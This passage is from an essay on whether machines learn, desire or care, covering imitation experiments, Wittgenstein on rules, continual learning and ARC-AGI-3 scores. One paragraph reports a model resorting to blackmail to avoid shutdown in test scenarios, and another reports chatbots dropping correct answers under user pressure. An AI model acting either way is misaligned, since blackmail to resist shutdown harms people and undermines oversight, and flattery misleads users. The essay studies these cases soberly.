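Tan argues that neither action nor pleasure is essential to desire. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that can't move but hope for sunshine and despair when it rains. They have desires but no way to act on them. In a 1991 experiment, heroin addicts in hospital pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so small that subjects in a separate study rated it worthless. They would not do this for salt water. They seem to have wanted the morphine but got no pleasure from it.

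In the brain, the learning signal involves a burst of dopamine. When experimenters played rats a tone and stimulated their dopamine cells just afterwards, the hearing areas of the rats' brains reorganised to pick up that tone better. This didn't happen when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors. Tan doesn't think that desire requires dopamine, because other kinds of system could produce a learning signal without it. One candidate is an *actor-critic* system, a reinforcement learner with two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow and signals when things go better or worse than expected. Tan concludes that if such a system represents some outcomes as rewards, it can plausibly have desires, whether or not it is conscious.

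Tan's examples don't quite show that a learning signal is enough for desire. The Weather Watchers can't act but do feel pleasure, and the addicts acted without feeling pleasure, so neither example shows a learning signal on its own. Many people would say that a system with the signal but no tendency to act or feel anything desires nothing. Tan also appeals to the idea that science discovers what a thing fundamentally is, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. But on that view, a liquid that merely behaves like water isn't water. By the same reasoning, if desire in animals turned out to be dopamine learning, a machine with a different kind of signal might have something that only resembles desire.

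Even if the theory is correct, MENACE has no desires, because nothing in its matchboxes represents a win, and the operator is the one who notices that the game is over. The case of a language model in training is less clear, since a separate program usually checks its answers and calculates the reward. The system may desire correct answers if that program counts as part of it, but otherwise the model just undergoes the changes. Surprisingly, the theory would also make desires depend on continued learning. The CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level when researchers tested it without further training, but it could hardly still desire to get there with no learning signal left.

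### Having a stake or only modelling one

Haugeland could accept all of this and still say that no machine gives a damn. Joseph Lemelin's *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) revives this objection against large language models. Lemelin argues that a system cannot understand unless it cares and can take responsibility. He contrasts this view with additive theories, which treat understanding as something that can be built up one component at a time. If he is right, a curiosity reward or a set of simulated needs would only be another component, and adding it would not make a machine understand.

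This raises the standard but makes it harder to say what would meet it. If no component can make the difference, then how a child, who also develops bit by bit, comes to care needs explaining too. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023), drawing on Haugeland and on Martin Heidegger, the philosopher he built on, is more hopeful. It suggests that people might eventually make computers give a damn by making them more responsive to limits, to time and to a complex world. Heidegger thought that human care is bound up with the knowledge that one will die, so a machine that can be copied and restarted would be further from caring than one that can't be.

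Some models already act as if shutdown mattered to them. In the scenarios that Kutasov and colleagues used in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail when an engineer was about to shut it down. This is weaker evidence that the model had something at stake than it would be for a person, because the model was trained on many stories in which characters, including machines, fight for their lives, and its weights would have survived the scenario whatever it did. What models say about themselves is no better evidence. Anthropic writes in its constitution that it hopes Claude will care about the people it talks to, and training towards that hope would produce caring words whether or not it produced any care.

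The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that a computer simulation of a brain need not be conscious any more than a simulated storm is wet. The comparison also applies to whether a learner has a stake in what happens. Simulated hunger is like the simulated storm, since it threatens nothing outside the program. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a simulated rat that learns the plan of a real maze has learned something that could guide a robot through it. Learning in the broad sense is like the calculation in this respect. A critic who thinks that learning in the full sense is more like the storm has to explain what the simulated rat failed to learn about the maze because it was never really hungry.

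## Learning from others: imitation, teaching and shared practice

MENACE and the rats in the maze learned by trial and error, whereas people learn most of their language, manners and trades from one another. Some philosophers think that a learner must join a practice, in which people share standards and hold each other to them, and that a machine can't do this. This may seem an odd complaint about language models, which learn from people more than any earlier machine did. They train on what people have written and then on people's judgements of their answers.

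### Copying an action and copying a result

A girl watches her father tap the lid of a jam jar with a spoon and then twist it off. If she taps and twists as he did, she copies his action, which psychologists call *imitation*. If she notices only that the lid comes off, and removes it by running hot water over it, she copies his result, which they call *emulation*. Her father is *teaching* her if he changes what he does to help her learn, for example by slowing down or moving her hand to the right place.

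To find out which of these a learner has copied, experimenters can take away the actor. Tennie, Call and Tomasello, in *Push or pull*, showed some apes and toddlers a person who pushed or pulled a door to open a box. Others saw the door open by itself, as if a ghost had moved it. A learner who copies only results could learn as much from the ghost as from the person. (Most of the apes needed neither, since they also opened the box without a demonstration.)

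Machines can also copy either actions or results. A network copies actions when it learns to match another player's recorded moves, and copies a result when it is rewarded for reaching the same position as that player. Pretraining a language model is closer to copying actions, because the model has to produce the same piece of text the writer did.

### Lighting a lamp with the head

In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király let 27 infants aged 14 months watch a woman switch on a lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead. For 14 of the infants, she first pretended to be cold and wrapped herself in a blanket, which she held closed with both hands. The other 13 could see that her hands were free. A week later the infants tried the lamp themselves. Sixty-nine per cent of those who had seen that her hands were free used their heads, compared with 21 per cent of those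 who had seen her holding the blanket. All the infants also used their hands.

Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had considered why the woman used her head. She must have had some reason to do something so odd when her hands were free, but when they were full she had no choice, while the infants could still use their own hands. On this reading, infants who can barely talk already have some sense of why a person chooses a method.

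Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, got almost the same result, with 71 per cent of infants copying the woman when her hands were free and 29 per cent when they were full. But the researchers suspected that the blanket wrapped around her had distracted the infants. With another 15 infants, she put the blanket on five minutes early and wore it while she played with them, kicking a ball. Her hands were still full when she later touched the lamp, so infants who reasoned about her choice should seldom have copied her, but 73 per cent did. When her hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table, 53 per cent copied her, though with so few infants this drop could be due to chance.

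Markus Paulus and colleagues had suggested instead that infants may find it easier to copy someone whose hands are on the table, because infants put their own hands there for balance when they lean forward. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argued that other explanations fitted those results as well. Balance also does not explain why the infants copied the woman in the familiar blanket, since her hands were not near the table.

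Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant difference in imitation between visible and covered experimenters' hands in two studies with 63 children. Half of the children in the laboratory and 42 per cent of those at home or in day care used their heads to light the lamp, compared with about 5 per cent of children who had seen no demonstration. The experimenters did not say they were cold, which may have made the covered hands harder to interpret. Still, the difference between free and occupied hands is fragile, and attention may explain it where it appears. The copying is much better established. An infant who copies whatever odd action she notices has learned a new way to light a lamp without knowing why anyone would use it.

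### Steps that do nothing

Older children copy useless actions even when they can see that the actions are useless. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. A person pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The top hole led only to a barrier, which the learners could see when the box was clear but not when it was opaque. Each learner tried both boxes.

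| Learners | Opaque box: share of pokes into the useless hole | Clear box: share of pokes into the useless hole |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

These are medians for small groups, but the pattern is clear. The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't tell what it did and mostly dropped it when they could, while the children copied it in both cases. Chimpanzees that started with the clear box kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque one. In further tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that touched the food over one that didn't, and avoided a rake with a barrier behind it that blocked the food.

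The children probably saw which step was useless. Horner and Whiten cite other experiments in which three-year-olds left out a mistaken step after the demonstrator said "Oops". During a trial run, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, so she left the room while they took their turn, but they still copied her. Clay and Tennie (2018), in *Is overimitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, compared 77 children with 46 bonobos and found that the children readily copied useless actions while no bonobo did. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues report in *Over-imitation* that adults also copy useless actions.

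The children may be learning a social norm rather than how to open a box. In some experiments, children protested when a puppet left out a useless step they had seen an adult perform, as though the puppet had broken a rule. *How not to find over-imitation in animals* argues that the purpose of such copying is to learn norms, and that experiments on animals have mostly overlooked this. It also argues that some primates and members of the dog family may have the capacity. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) similarly attribute the behaviour to children's growing grasp of social as well as causal constraints. A child who lays the fork on the left is learning a local custom, so she has nothing to gain from asking what would go wrong if it lay on the right.

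How faithfully children copy also depends on where they grow up. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, notes that children in Vanuatu copy useless steps more faithfully than children in the United States. So we can't generalize from a few Scottish nursery children, or from American children, to the whole species.

### A wheel that got faster

People can even improve a technique without understanding it much better. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Weights near the axle make a wheel easier to spin, and a wheel whose centre of mass starts high and forward picks up speed sooner. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each had five tries at making the wheel faster. Each student after the first in a chain began by seeing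 the previous student's last two settings and their speeds.

The final wheels averaged about 124 metres an hour in the first generation and about 146 in the fifth, out of a possible maximum of around 154. After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. They averaged 4.6 correct answers in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. Their understanding, as far as this test could measure it, had not improved along with the wheels.

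In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, and they tried a narrower range of wheels.

A second French team repeated the wheel experiment and got a different result for understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* points out that the original test offered "no difference" as an answer to every question, although it was never correct. Students who expected the answers to be evenly spread might have chosen it a third of the time. When the team used a longer test without this option, understanding did rise as the wheels got faster. This casts doubt on the claim that the students learned nothing about why their wheels worked.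 It doesn't show that their understanding made the wheels faster, because students who inherit good wheels also see more good wheels.

The original students also understood something about the wheel. With three options per question, guessing would have earned about 3.3 out of 10, and even the first generation did better. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin points out that the students avoided settings that made the wheel worse in both respects, and that imperfect understanding is still understanding. François Osiurak and two colleagues argue that improvements in tools depend on "causal understanding", but Heyes calls the term slippery and complains that they don't make clear how it differs from other kinds of reasoning. Both experiments found that a chain of people can get close to the best design while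 each person has only a partial and often mistaken idea of why it works.

The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Bitter manioc is a root that releases cyanide unless people prepare it properly in several steps. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes communities that have passed on the procedure for generations without knowing what each step does. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts this but argues that such knowledge is safe only while circumstances stay the same. If the usual materials run out, only someone who knows why a step works can look for a substitute without guessing.

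That is a real advantage of understanding, and the two pupils who learned long division differed in the same way. But most people also learn to cook, speak and behave at table by copying methods without knowing why they work, so the complaint that a machine merely copies applies to them too.

### Sutton and Patel on imitation

Richard Sutton would say that imitation plays only a minor part in how even people learn. When Patel suggested in their interview that children begin by imitating, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown how. Psychologists, he said, recognise basic animal processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He argued that animals see what happens and what their own actions lead to, but never receive examples of the right action.

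Patel replied with another of Henrich's examples. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from finding the seal to preparing the meat safely, and nobody could work them all out alone. A young hunter has to copy his elders before he can make small changes. Sutton said he saw it the same way, but called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction.

Sutton is right about one important difference between infants and language models. An infant who hears her mother say "milk" has a sound to aim at, but she can't see what her mother's tongue is doing. She has to find the movements by trying. In the terms used above, she has been given a result and not an action, whereas a language model in pretraining gets exactly the output it should have produced. The evidence on newborns also gives him some support. Scientists long believed that newborns copy faces, but when researchers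 followed 106 infants, the infants were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different one. (Other studies have found large effects, and the dispute continues.)

The squirrel is a less helpful example than the young zebra finch, which memorises an adult male's song and then practises for weeks until its own song resembles the one it remembers. Copying is therefore not confined to people, and it works together with trial and error. Whether it is a "small thing" depends on what one is measuring. A hunter may share nearly all his learning processes with a squirrel, but he would starve without what he copied from his elders. Even if Sutton is right about which kind of learning came first, what people build on top of it is still learning.

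### The argument from shared practice

The protesting children seem to have learned that there is a right way to open the box, which goes beyond copying. Some philosophers hold that this sense of right and wrong can only come from other people.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) makes the most influential case that following a rule correctly depends on a shared practice. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and tests him on numbers up to 1,000. Asked to continue past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is doing the same as before. The examples he learned from don't prove him wrong, because they all stopped at 1,000. Wittgenstein thought that an explanation wouldn't settle the matter either, since the pupil could misapply that too. In his view, 1,002 is right because people have an established practice of adding two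 and train their children in it. He said in a related passage that if whatever seemed right to someone were right, it would make no sense to talk about "right".

Hamlyn, who denied that conditioning is learning, applied a similar idea to children in *Experience and the Growth of Understanding* (1978). He thought that to know something, a child must have some appreciation of the difference between getting it right and getting it wrong. She gains this from people who correct her, but only if she takes what they do as correction, which requires that she already have a relationship with them.

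Put together, the argument runs:

1. To learn something in the full sense, one must come to meet a standard of correctness.
2. Such standards exist only within a practice that people share.
3. A newcomer acquires the standards only if members of the practice correct her and hold her responsible.
4. Nobody holds a machine responsible in this way.
5. So machines do not learn in the full sense.

### A model that people correct

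A chatbot whose answers people have rated is a good test of this argument, because people's corrections have shaped it far more than they shaped MENACE.

Learning plausibly involves a standard, since even Mitchell's broad definition includes a performance measure. The claim that standards exist only within a shared practice holds for words, because "sheep" is the right word for a sheep only among people who use it that way, but it doesn't hold for archery. A castaway who makes a bow can see her arrow fall short of a rabbit, and an arrow that falls short has missed even if she thinks it hit. The results of an action can correct a learner when no one else is there, as they did for the rats that ran into blind alleys. So the argument doesn't apply to a machine that learns to walk or to balance a pole.

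Chatbots are supposed to give answers that people find helpful, polite and clear, and human raters supply the standard. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it hired about 40 people to compare answers. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. The raters shared the standard only loosely, and it was partly the company's, since they worked from its instructions. But pupils still learn to write even though teachers also disagree when they mark the same essays.

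Hamlyn would object that the chatbot doesn't take the ratings as correction. When a girl calls a sheep a dog and her mother says "No, that's a sheep", the girl has to realise that her mother is telling her she was wrong. If she only learned to avoid saying "dog" because it led to a disapproving noise, she wouldn't have understood the correction. A rating works more like the noise, because it changes the model's weights in the same way whether or not the model could understand it.

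In conversation, however, a chatbot told that its program fails on an empty list will usually look for the fault and repair it, which is more than avoiding a noise. Someone who grasps a standard should also be able to reject a bad correction, and researchers can test this. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that several chatbots often withdrew correct answers when a user merely asked if they were sure. Those models seemed to be following the user instead of the standard. They are now old, and a newer model that defended its correct answers and gave up its mistakes would come much closer to what Hamlyn asked for.

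People generally don't hold machines responsible. They do scold chatbots, but they turn to the company when something has to be put right. In 2024 an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight, and the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

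It is less clear why this should matter to learning. Suppose a joiner shows two apprentices exactly what is wrong with every joint they spoil, but makes one pay for the wasted wood and never blames the other. The second may become careless, but if he pays attention he can learn to cut the joints just as well, because correction teaches him the standard. Blame would at most give him a motive to concentrate. Parents also correct a toddler's grammar long before they hold her responsible for anything, so the objection that infants learn without grasping what their learning is for applies here too.

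Responsibility matters more to what people do with a practice after learning it than to the learning itself. A master joiner can judge other people's work, answer for her own and help to change what counts as good joinery. A chatbot can suggest changes to a standard, but it has no standing to insist on them. So the argument gives a good reason to say that chatbots are not full members of our practices, but not to deny that they have learned from those practices.

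### Collins on socialisation

The sociologist Harry Collins makes a version of the argument that depends less on blame. In the 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published instructions alone, and all those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. Much of the skill was *tacit*, meaning that the people who had it hadn't put it into words and often didn't know they had it.

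Collins later distinguished kinds of tacit knowledge. A machine might acquire the kind needed to balance on a bicycle, because balancing depends only on the body and the laws of mechanics. Riding in traffic requires another kind, because it depends on what drivers and cyclists in a particular city expect of each other, and these expectations change. Collins argued that the only way to acquire such knowledge is to live among the people who have it, and that computers would lack it until someone found a way to socialise them.

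In the 1990s he proposed a test in which a computer would have to edit a badly typed passage as a competent speaker would, correcting the mistakes but keeping any deliberate misspellings. No program of the time could do this for arbitrary text. Language models now do it routinely, although nobody has raised them as people raise children. Either they have acquired some of our shared tacit knowledge from writing alone, or the test didn't require it.

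The laser builders' experience suggests that writing leaves out a good deal, and a model can't visit a laboratory as they did. But the models learned from far more writing than a few articles on lasers, and it included arguments, apologies and complaints. Collins's point about change is harder to answer, because a person who lives in a city keeps up with its manners without trying, whereas a model's training ends on a certain date.

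### Machines that learn from one another

A chatbot trained on human ratings learns from people one judgement at a time. Other experiments have paired machines with a skilled partner to see whether they would learn by watching it. In 2021 Kamal Ndousse and colleagues placed reinforcement learners in a grid where they earned reward for visiting several goals in a hidden order and lost some for each mistake. Exploring alone lost them a lot of reward. They could see experts who knew the order, but ordinary learners mostly failed to make use of them.

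Ndousse and colleagues then also trained the learners to predict what they would see next, which they could do well only by keeping track of the experts. The learners began to follow the experts, and in a new environment they could take cues from the experts there. When training also included time alone, they kept the skill after the experts had gone. This supports Sutton's view that prediction is more basic than imitation, since the copying here developed from prediction and reward.

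Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the idea further in 2023. Their agents had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order in a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. During training, an expert showed the way but sometimes vanished, so the agent did better if it remembered the route. The trained agent could follow a demonstrator, including a human player, in a world it had never seen and repeat the route after the demonstrator had left. Heyes reports that many researchers who study culture define copying as taking in another's behaviour and producing matching behaviour, regardless of the process that connects the two. By that definition the agent copied, although, like the children with the box, it had no means of knowing why the order was right.

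Chains of agents can also improve on what they inherit. In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained successive generations of agents, each of which could watch the one before but also had to explore alone. With the right balance of watching and exploring, later generations did better than agents that had the same total experience within a single lifetime. As in the wheel experiment, the improvement didn't require any agent to hold a theory.

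These agents copied routes that the designers had made correct, but in a naming game the players set the standard. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play one in random pairs. Both players picked a name from a list, scoring points if they picked the same one and losing points if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its own last few rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Soon nearly the whole group used one name. Groups sometimes favoured a particular name even when single agents had shown no preference for it, and a small number of agents that kept using another name could get the others to switch to it.

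Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in a reply the same year that the models had encountered such games in their training data, recognised this one and reproduced the known outcome. That could explain why the agents so readily repeated a name that had worked, but not which name a group settled on, since that depended partly on chance meetings. People who play coordination games also usually know that the aim is to agree, and they still have to reach an agreement.

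A convention of this kind falls short of the practices Wittgenstein had in mind. Agents changed names because a mismatch lost them points, and there is no sign that they thought a partner who used another name had done something wrong. Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) built something closer to such a practice in a simulated world where one kind of berry was poisonous but harmed agents only later. Agents could punish each other for eating it, and they learned to avoid it better when it was taboo. A pointless taboo on a harmless berry also helped, because it gave the agents more practice in punishing and complying. But the designers had decided what was taboo and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, whereas the children who scolded the puppet had worked out the rule themselves and defended it without being rewarded.

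### Passing on culture and making discoveries

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, accepts that language models are good at learning from others, but thinks this is all they do. With Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy (2023), she described them as *cultural technologies*, which pass on what people have already found out, as writing and libraries do. Children imitate too, but they also try to find out the truth about the world. In a 2025 *Science* article, Henry Farrell, Gopnik and two colleagues compared large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which organise knowledge scattered among many people.

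Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested the difference between imitation and discovery by asking children, adults and several language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. Most people associate rulers with compasses, and so do most texts, but only the teapot helps with this task. Children aged three to seven usually chose the teapot, and the models did worse on the whole. The models are now old, and a test with a few household objects can't establish a lasting boundary between imitation and discovery.

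The distinction fits pretraining well, since a model that only predicts text gets no chance to try the teapot, but it fits later training less well. AlphaProof, for example, began with proofs written by people, then found its own by trial and error. Gopnik could fairly reply that such a system has gone beyond imitation because it no longer learns only from people.

The wheel experiment makes it harder to distinguish passing on knowledge from discovering it, even in people. For the most part, each student inherited two settings, altered them slightly and passed on their last two. No student discovered how to build a fast wheel, but by the fifth generation the chain had come close to the best design. If a chain of people can discover something that none of them discovered individually, a system that varies what it has copied and keeps what works may be able to do so too.

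## Whether a system whose weights are fixed still learns

Each student in the wheel experiment passed on two settings, so the chain kept its progress after the student left. A chatbot often keeps less. Suppose Maria tells a coding assistant on Monday that her firm puts the day before the month in dates. The assistant, whose weights stay the same throughout, gets her dates right all afternoon but puts the month first again in a new conversation on Tuesday.

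Whether anything learned on Monday depends on what counts as the learner. If it is the model alone, nothing was learned, because Maria's correction didn't change the model's weights. The model together with the conversation did improve, but only for an afternoon. The improvement would have lasted if the assistant had saved a note to read at the start of later conversations, as many assistants can. The company might also use Maria's correction to train its next version, and then the training process would have learned from her, though perhaps months later.

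### Sutton and Javed on continual learning

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab to build machines that learn from their own experience, take the learner to be the model. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that all learning is continual. People and animals act and learn at the same time, so the phrase "continual learning" would once have seemed redundant. A language model learns during training and then stops, because its weights never change while people use it. Their argument is roughly this:

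1. A system learns in use only if its experience changes it.
2. Using a language model doesn't change its weights.
3. So a language model doesn't learn in use.

The conclusion follows only if changes to the weights are the only changes that count as learning. When an interviewer mentioned assistants that remember things about her, Javed answered that more context changes a model's state, but the model learned in training what to do with each state. On this view, Maria's assistant is like a lift, which records which buttons people press and stops at those floors without learning anything.

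Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a frozen model has never learned, because a system can act on what it has learned without learning any more. A woman who stopped studying French years ago and no longer picks up new words still learned the French she speaks. Similarly, on Butlin's account of goals, an Atari-playing system can keep its goal after engineers freeze its weights, because its moves still result from the outcomes of earlier moves.

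### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed think that stopping learning is a serious defect because of what they call the *big world hypothesis*. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their 2024 definition, that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". The world contains other agents as complex as the learner, so no learner can hold a complete model of it. It must rely on approximations, and an approximation that suits one part of the world will be wrong in another.

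For example, suppose a forecaster alternates between two valleys, spending ten days at a time in each. One valley is always at 10 degrees and the other always at 20. The forecaster can store only one number, its forecast, and can't tell which valley it is in. The best fixed forecast is 15, which is wrong by 5 degrees every day. A learner that moves its forecast halfway towards each day's temperature is wrong by about 10 degrees on the first day after a move, then by 5, then by 2.5. Its average error over the ten days is about 2 degrees. It does better than the fixed forecast because it keeps adjusting, even though the temperature of each valley never changes.

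Researchers call this *tracking*. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues describe the small agent's task as choosing what to take in, what to keep and what to discard. In experiments, researchers have often made an agent small by limiting its memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a formal treatment that needs no such limit, because an agent that is part of its environment always has less capacity than the whole environment.

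The opposing view starts from the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), who think that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of reality. If they are right, an agent trained on enough simulated worlds might need no further learning to cope with the real one. One of Sutton and Javed's interviewers pointed out that several self-driving car companies already train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to find and fix the places where the simulation differs from the road, and that he wants the agent to do this itself.

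An assistant could not learn from general knowledge or a perfect simulator how Maria's firm writes its dates. Sutton and Javed are therefore right that something has to adjust after training, but it need not be the weights. A forecaster in the valleys could also follow the fixed rule "predict yesterday's temperature" and update only its memory of that temperature. It would be wrong by 10 degrees on its first day in a new valley and right for the other nine, so it would do better than the learner that adjusts its forecast by halves.

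### Finding a hidden rule in four trials

Language models do something similar when they improve within a conversation. Suppose a user thinks of a rule for whole numbers, and the model has to find it by naming numbers and being told whether each one fits. The table tracks four of the many rules the model might consider.

| Trial | Model's number | User's reply | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
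| 1 | 12 | Yes | even; above 10; multiple of 3; multiple of 6 |
| 2 | 14 | No | multiple of 3; multiple of 6 |
| 3 | 9 | Yes | multiple of 3 |
| 4 | 21 | Yes | multiple of 3 |

The model can predict the reply on the fourth trial, but not on the first. Its output depends on its weights and the text so far. The weights are the same on every trial, but by the fourth the text includes three results. If the user deletes the conversation, the model has to start guessing again. If she instead pastes the conversation into a fresh copy of the model, that copy can use the rule immediately.

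Researchers have found some of the mechanisms behind this. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "Maria Rossi" has appeared once in the input, a model with such heads is more likely to continue a later "Maria" with "Rossi". Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that a simple transformer layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, on examples in its input. Fixed weights can therefore encode a learning procedure whose results are stored in the network's activity.

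Every learner has some part that stays fixed. Michie's instructions for adding and removing beads never changed, and neither does the formula for Q-learning, but the beads and the table of values did change. So the model can still count as learning even if, as Javed could say, it only does what training prepared it to do with each input. The lift differs from all of these because storing button presses doesn't make it any better at its job, whereas the model's fourth prediction is better than its first because of what happened in between.

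Another objection is that the examples may only remind a model of a task it already knows. Sewon Min and colleagues found evidence for this in 2022, when choosing the examples' labels at random barely lowered models' performance. The examples seemed to show the models what kind of task it was without teaching them the answers. In 2023, however, Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that favourable film reviews were labelled negative and unfavourable ones positive. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, while large ones tended to follow the swapped labels. The large models could not have been recalling the usual answers, since those were now wrong.

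### Games without instructions

A stronger test would use a task that the model could not have learned beforehand. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued for such tests since 2019, when he proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By that definition, skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a designer can build it in or produce it through enormous amounts of practice. A fair comparison accounts for a system's prior knowledge, how much experience it needed, and how different the new task was from the old ones.

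The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a set of games on this idea and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to act to discover the goal and how to reach it. Models are told only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept only games that at least two of ten ordinary people could finish when they first played them.

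The scoring rewards learning from little experience. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a small bonus for beating the person. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that fails to finish gets nothing. The Foundation does not count the model's reasoning between moves, so the score measures how efficiently a model uses experience but not how efficiently it uses computing power.

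When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, but models could hardly play. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In April, the Foundation revised its figures and put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent. Scores then rose much faster.

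| Date in 2026 | Model | Test set-up | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Standard | under 1% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the Provider Adapter runs at maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. The testers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. By October, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, took it as established that models with a suitable set-up could do well.

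These results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim, in his interview with Patel, that language models can't be surprised by what happens and don't adjust to the unexpected. Patel answered that models do adjust within a context, such as by abandoning a failing approach to a mathematics problem. The games offer stronger evidence, because the unexpected result comes from outside the model. In one run, Astra, which could also write and run code, built a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a program that compared its predictions with what the game showed. Sutton also said in 2026 that nobody in the field had a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed this to models built on concepts the system discovered for itself. Astra's maze solver is a counterexample to Sutton's version, but whether it refutes Javed's depends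 on how many of the concepts came from training.

### What the model keeps between moves

Astra had the same weights in both rows of the table but a different *harness*, the software that shows the model each new screen and passes on its moves. The Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

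OpenAI studied the effect of such memory in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Under the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move. It could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The set-up also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

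Memory made more difference to Astra's scores than extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, and 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two models played under different conditions.

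People disagree about which condition is fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its uniform set-up as the way to compare models from different companies. It also worries about harnesses that contain human ideas. A harness that researchers at Duke University had tailored to a few games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. But a harness that only keeps the model's own thoughts adds no human ideas about the game. A person who forgot her reasoning after each move would also play badly, and nobody would take her score as a measure of how well people learn. So if we ask whether a system learns in use, the model with its memory is a better candidate for the learner than the weights alone.

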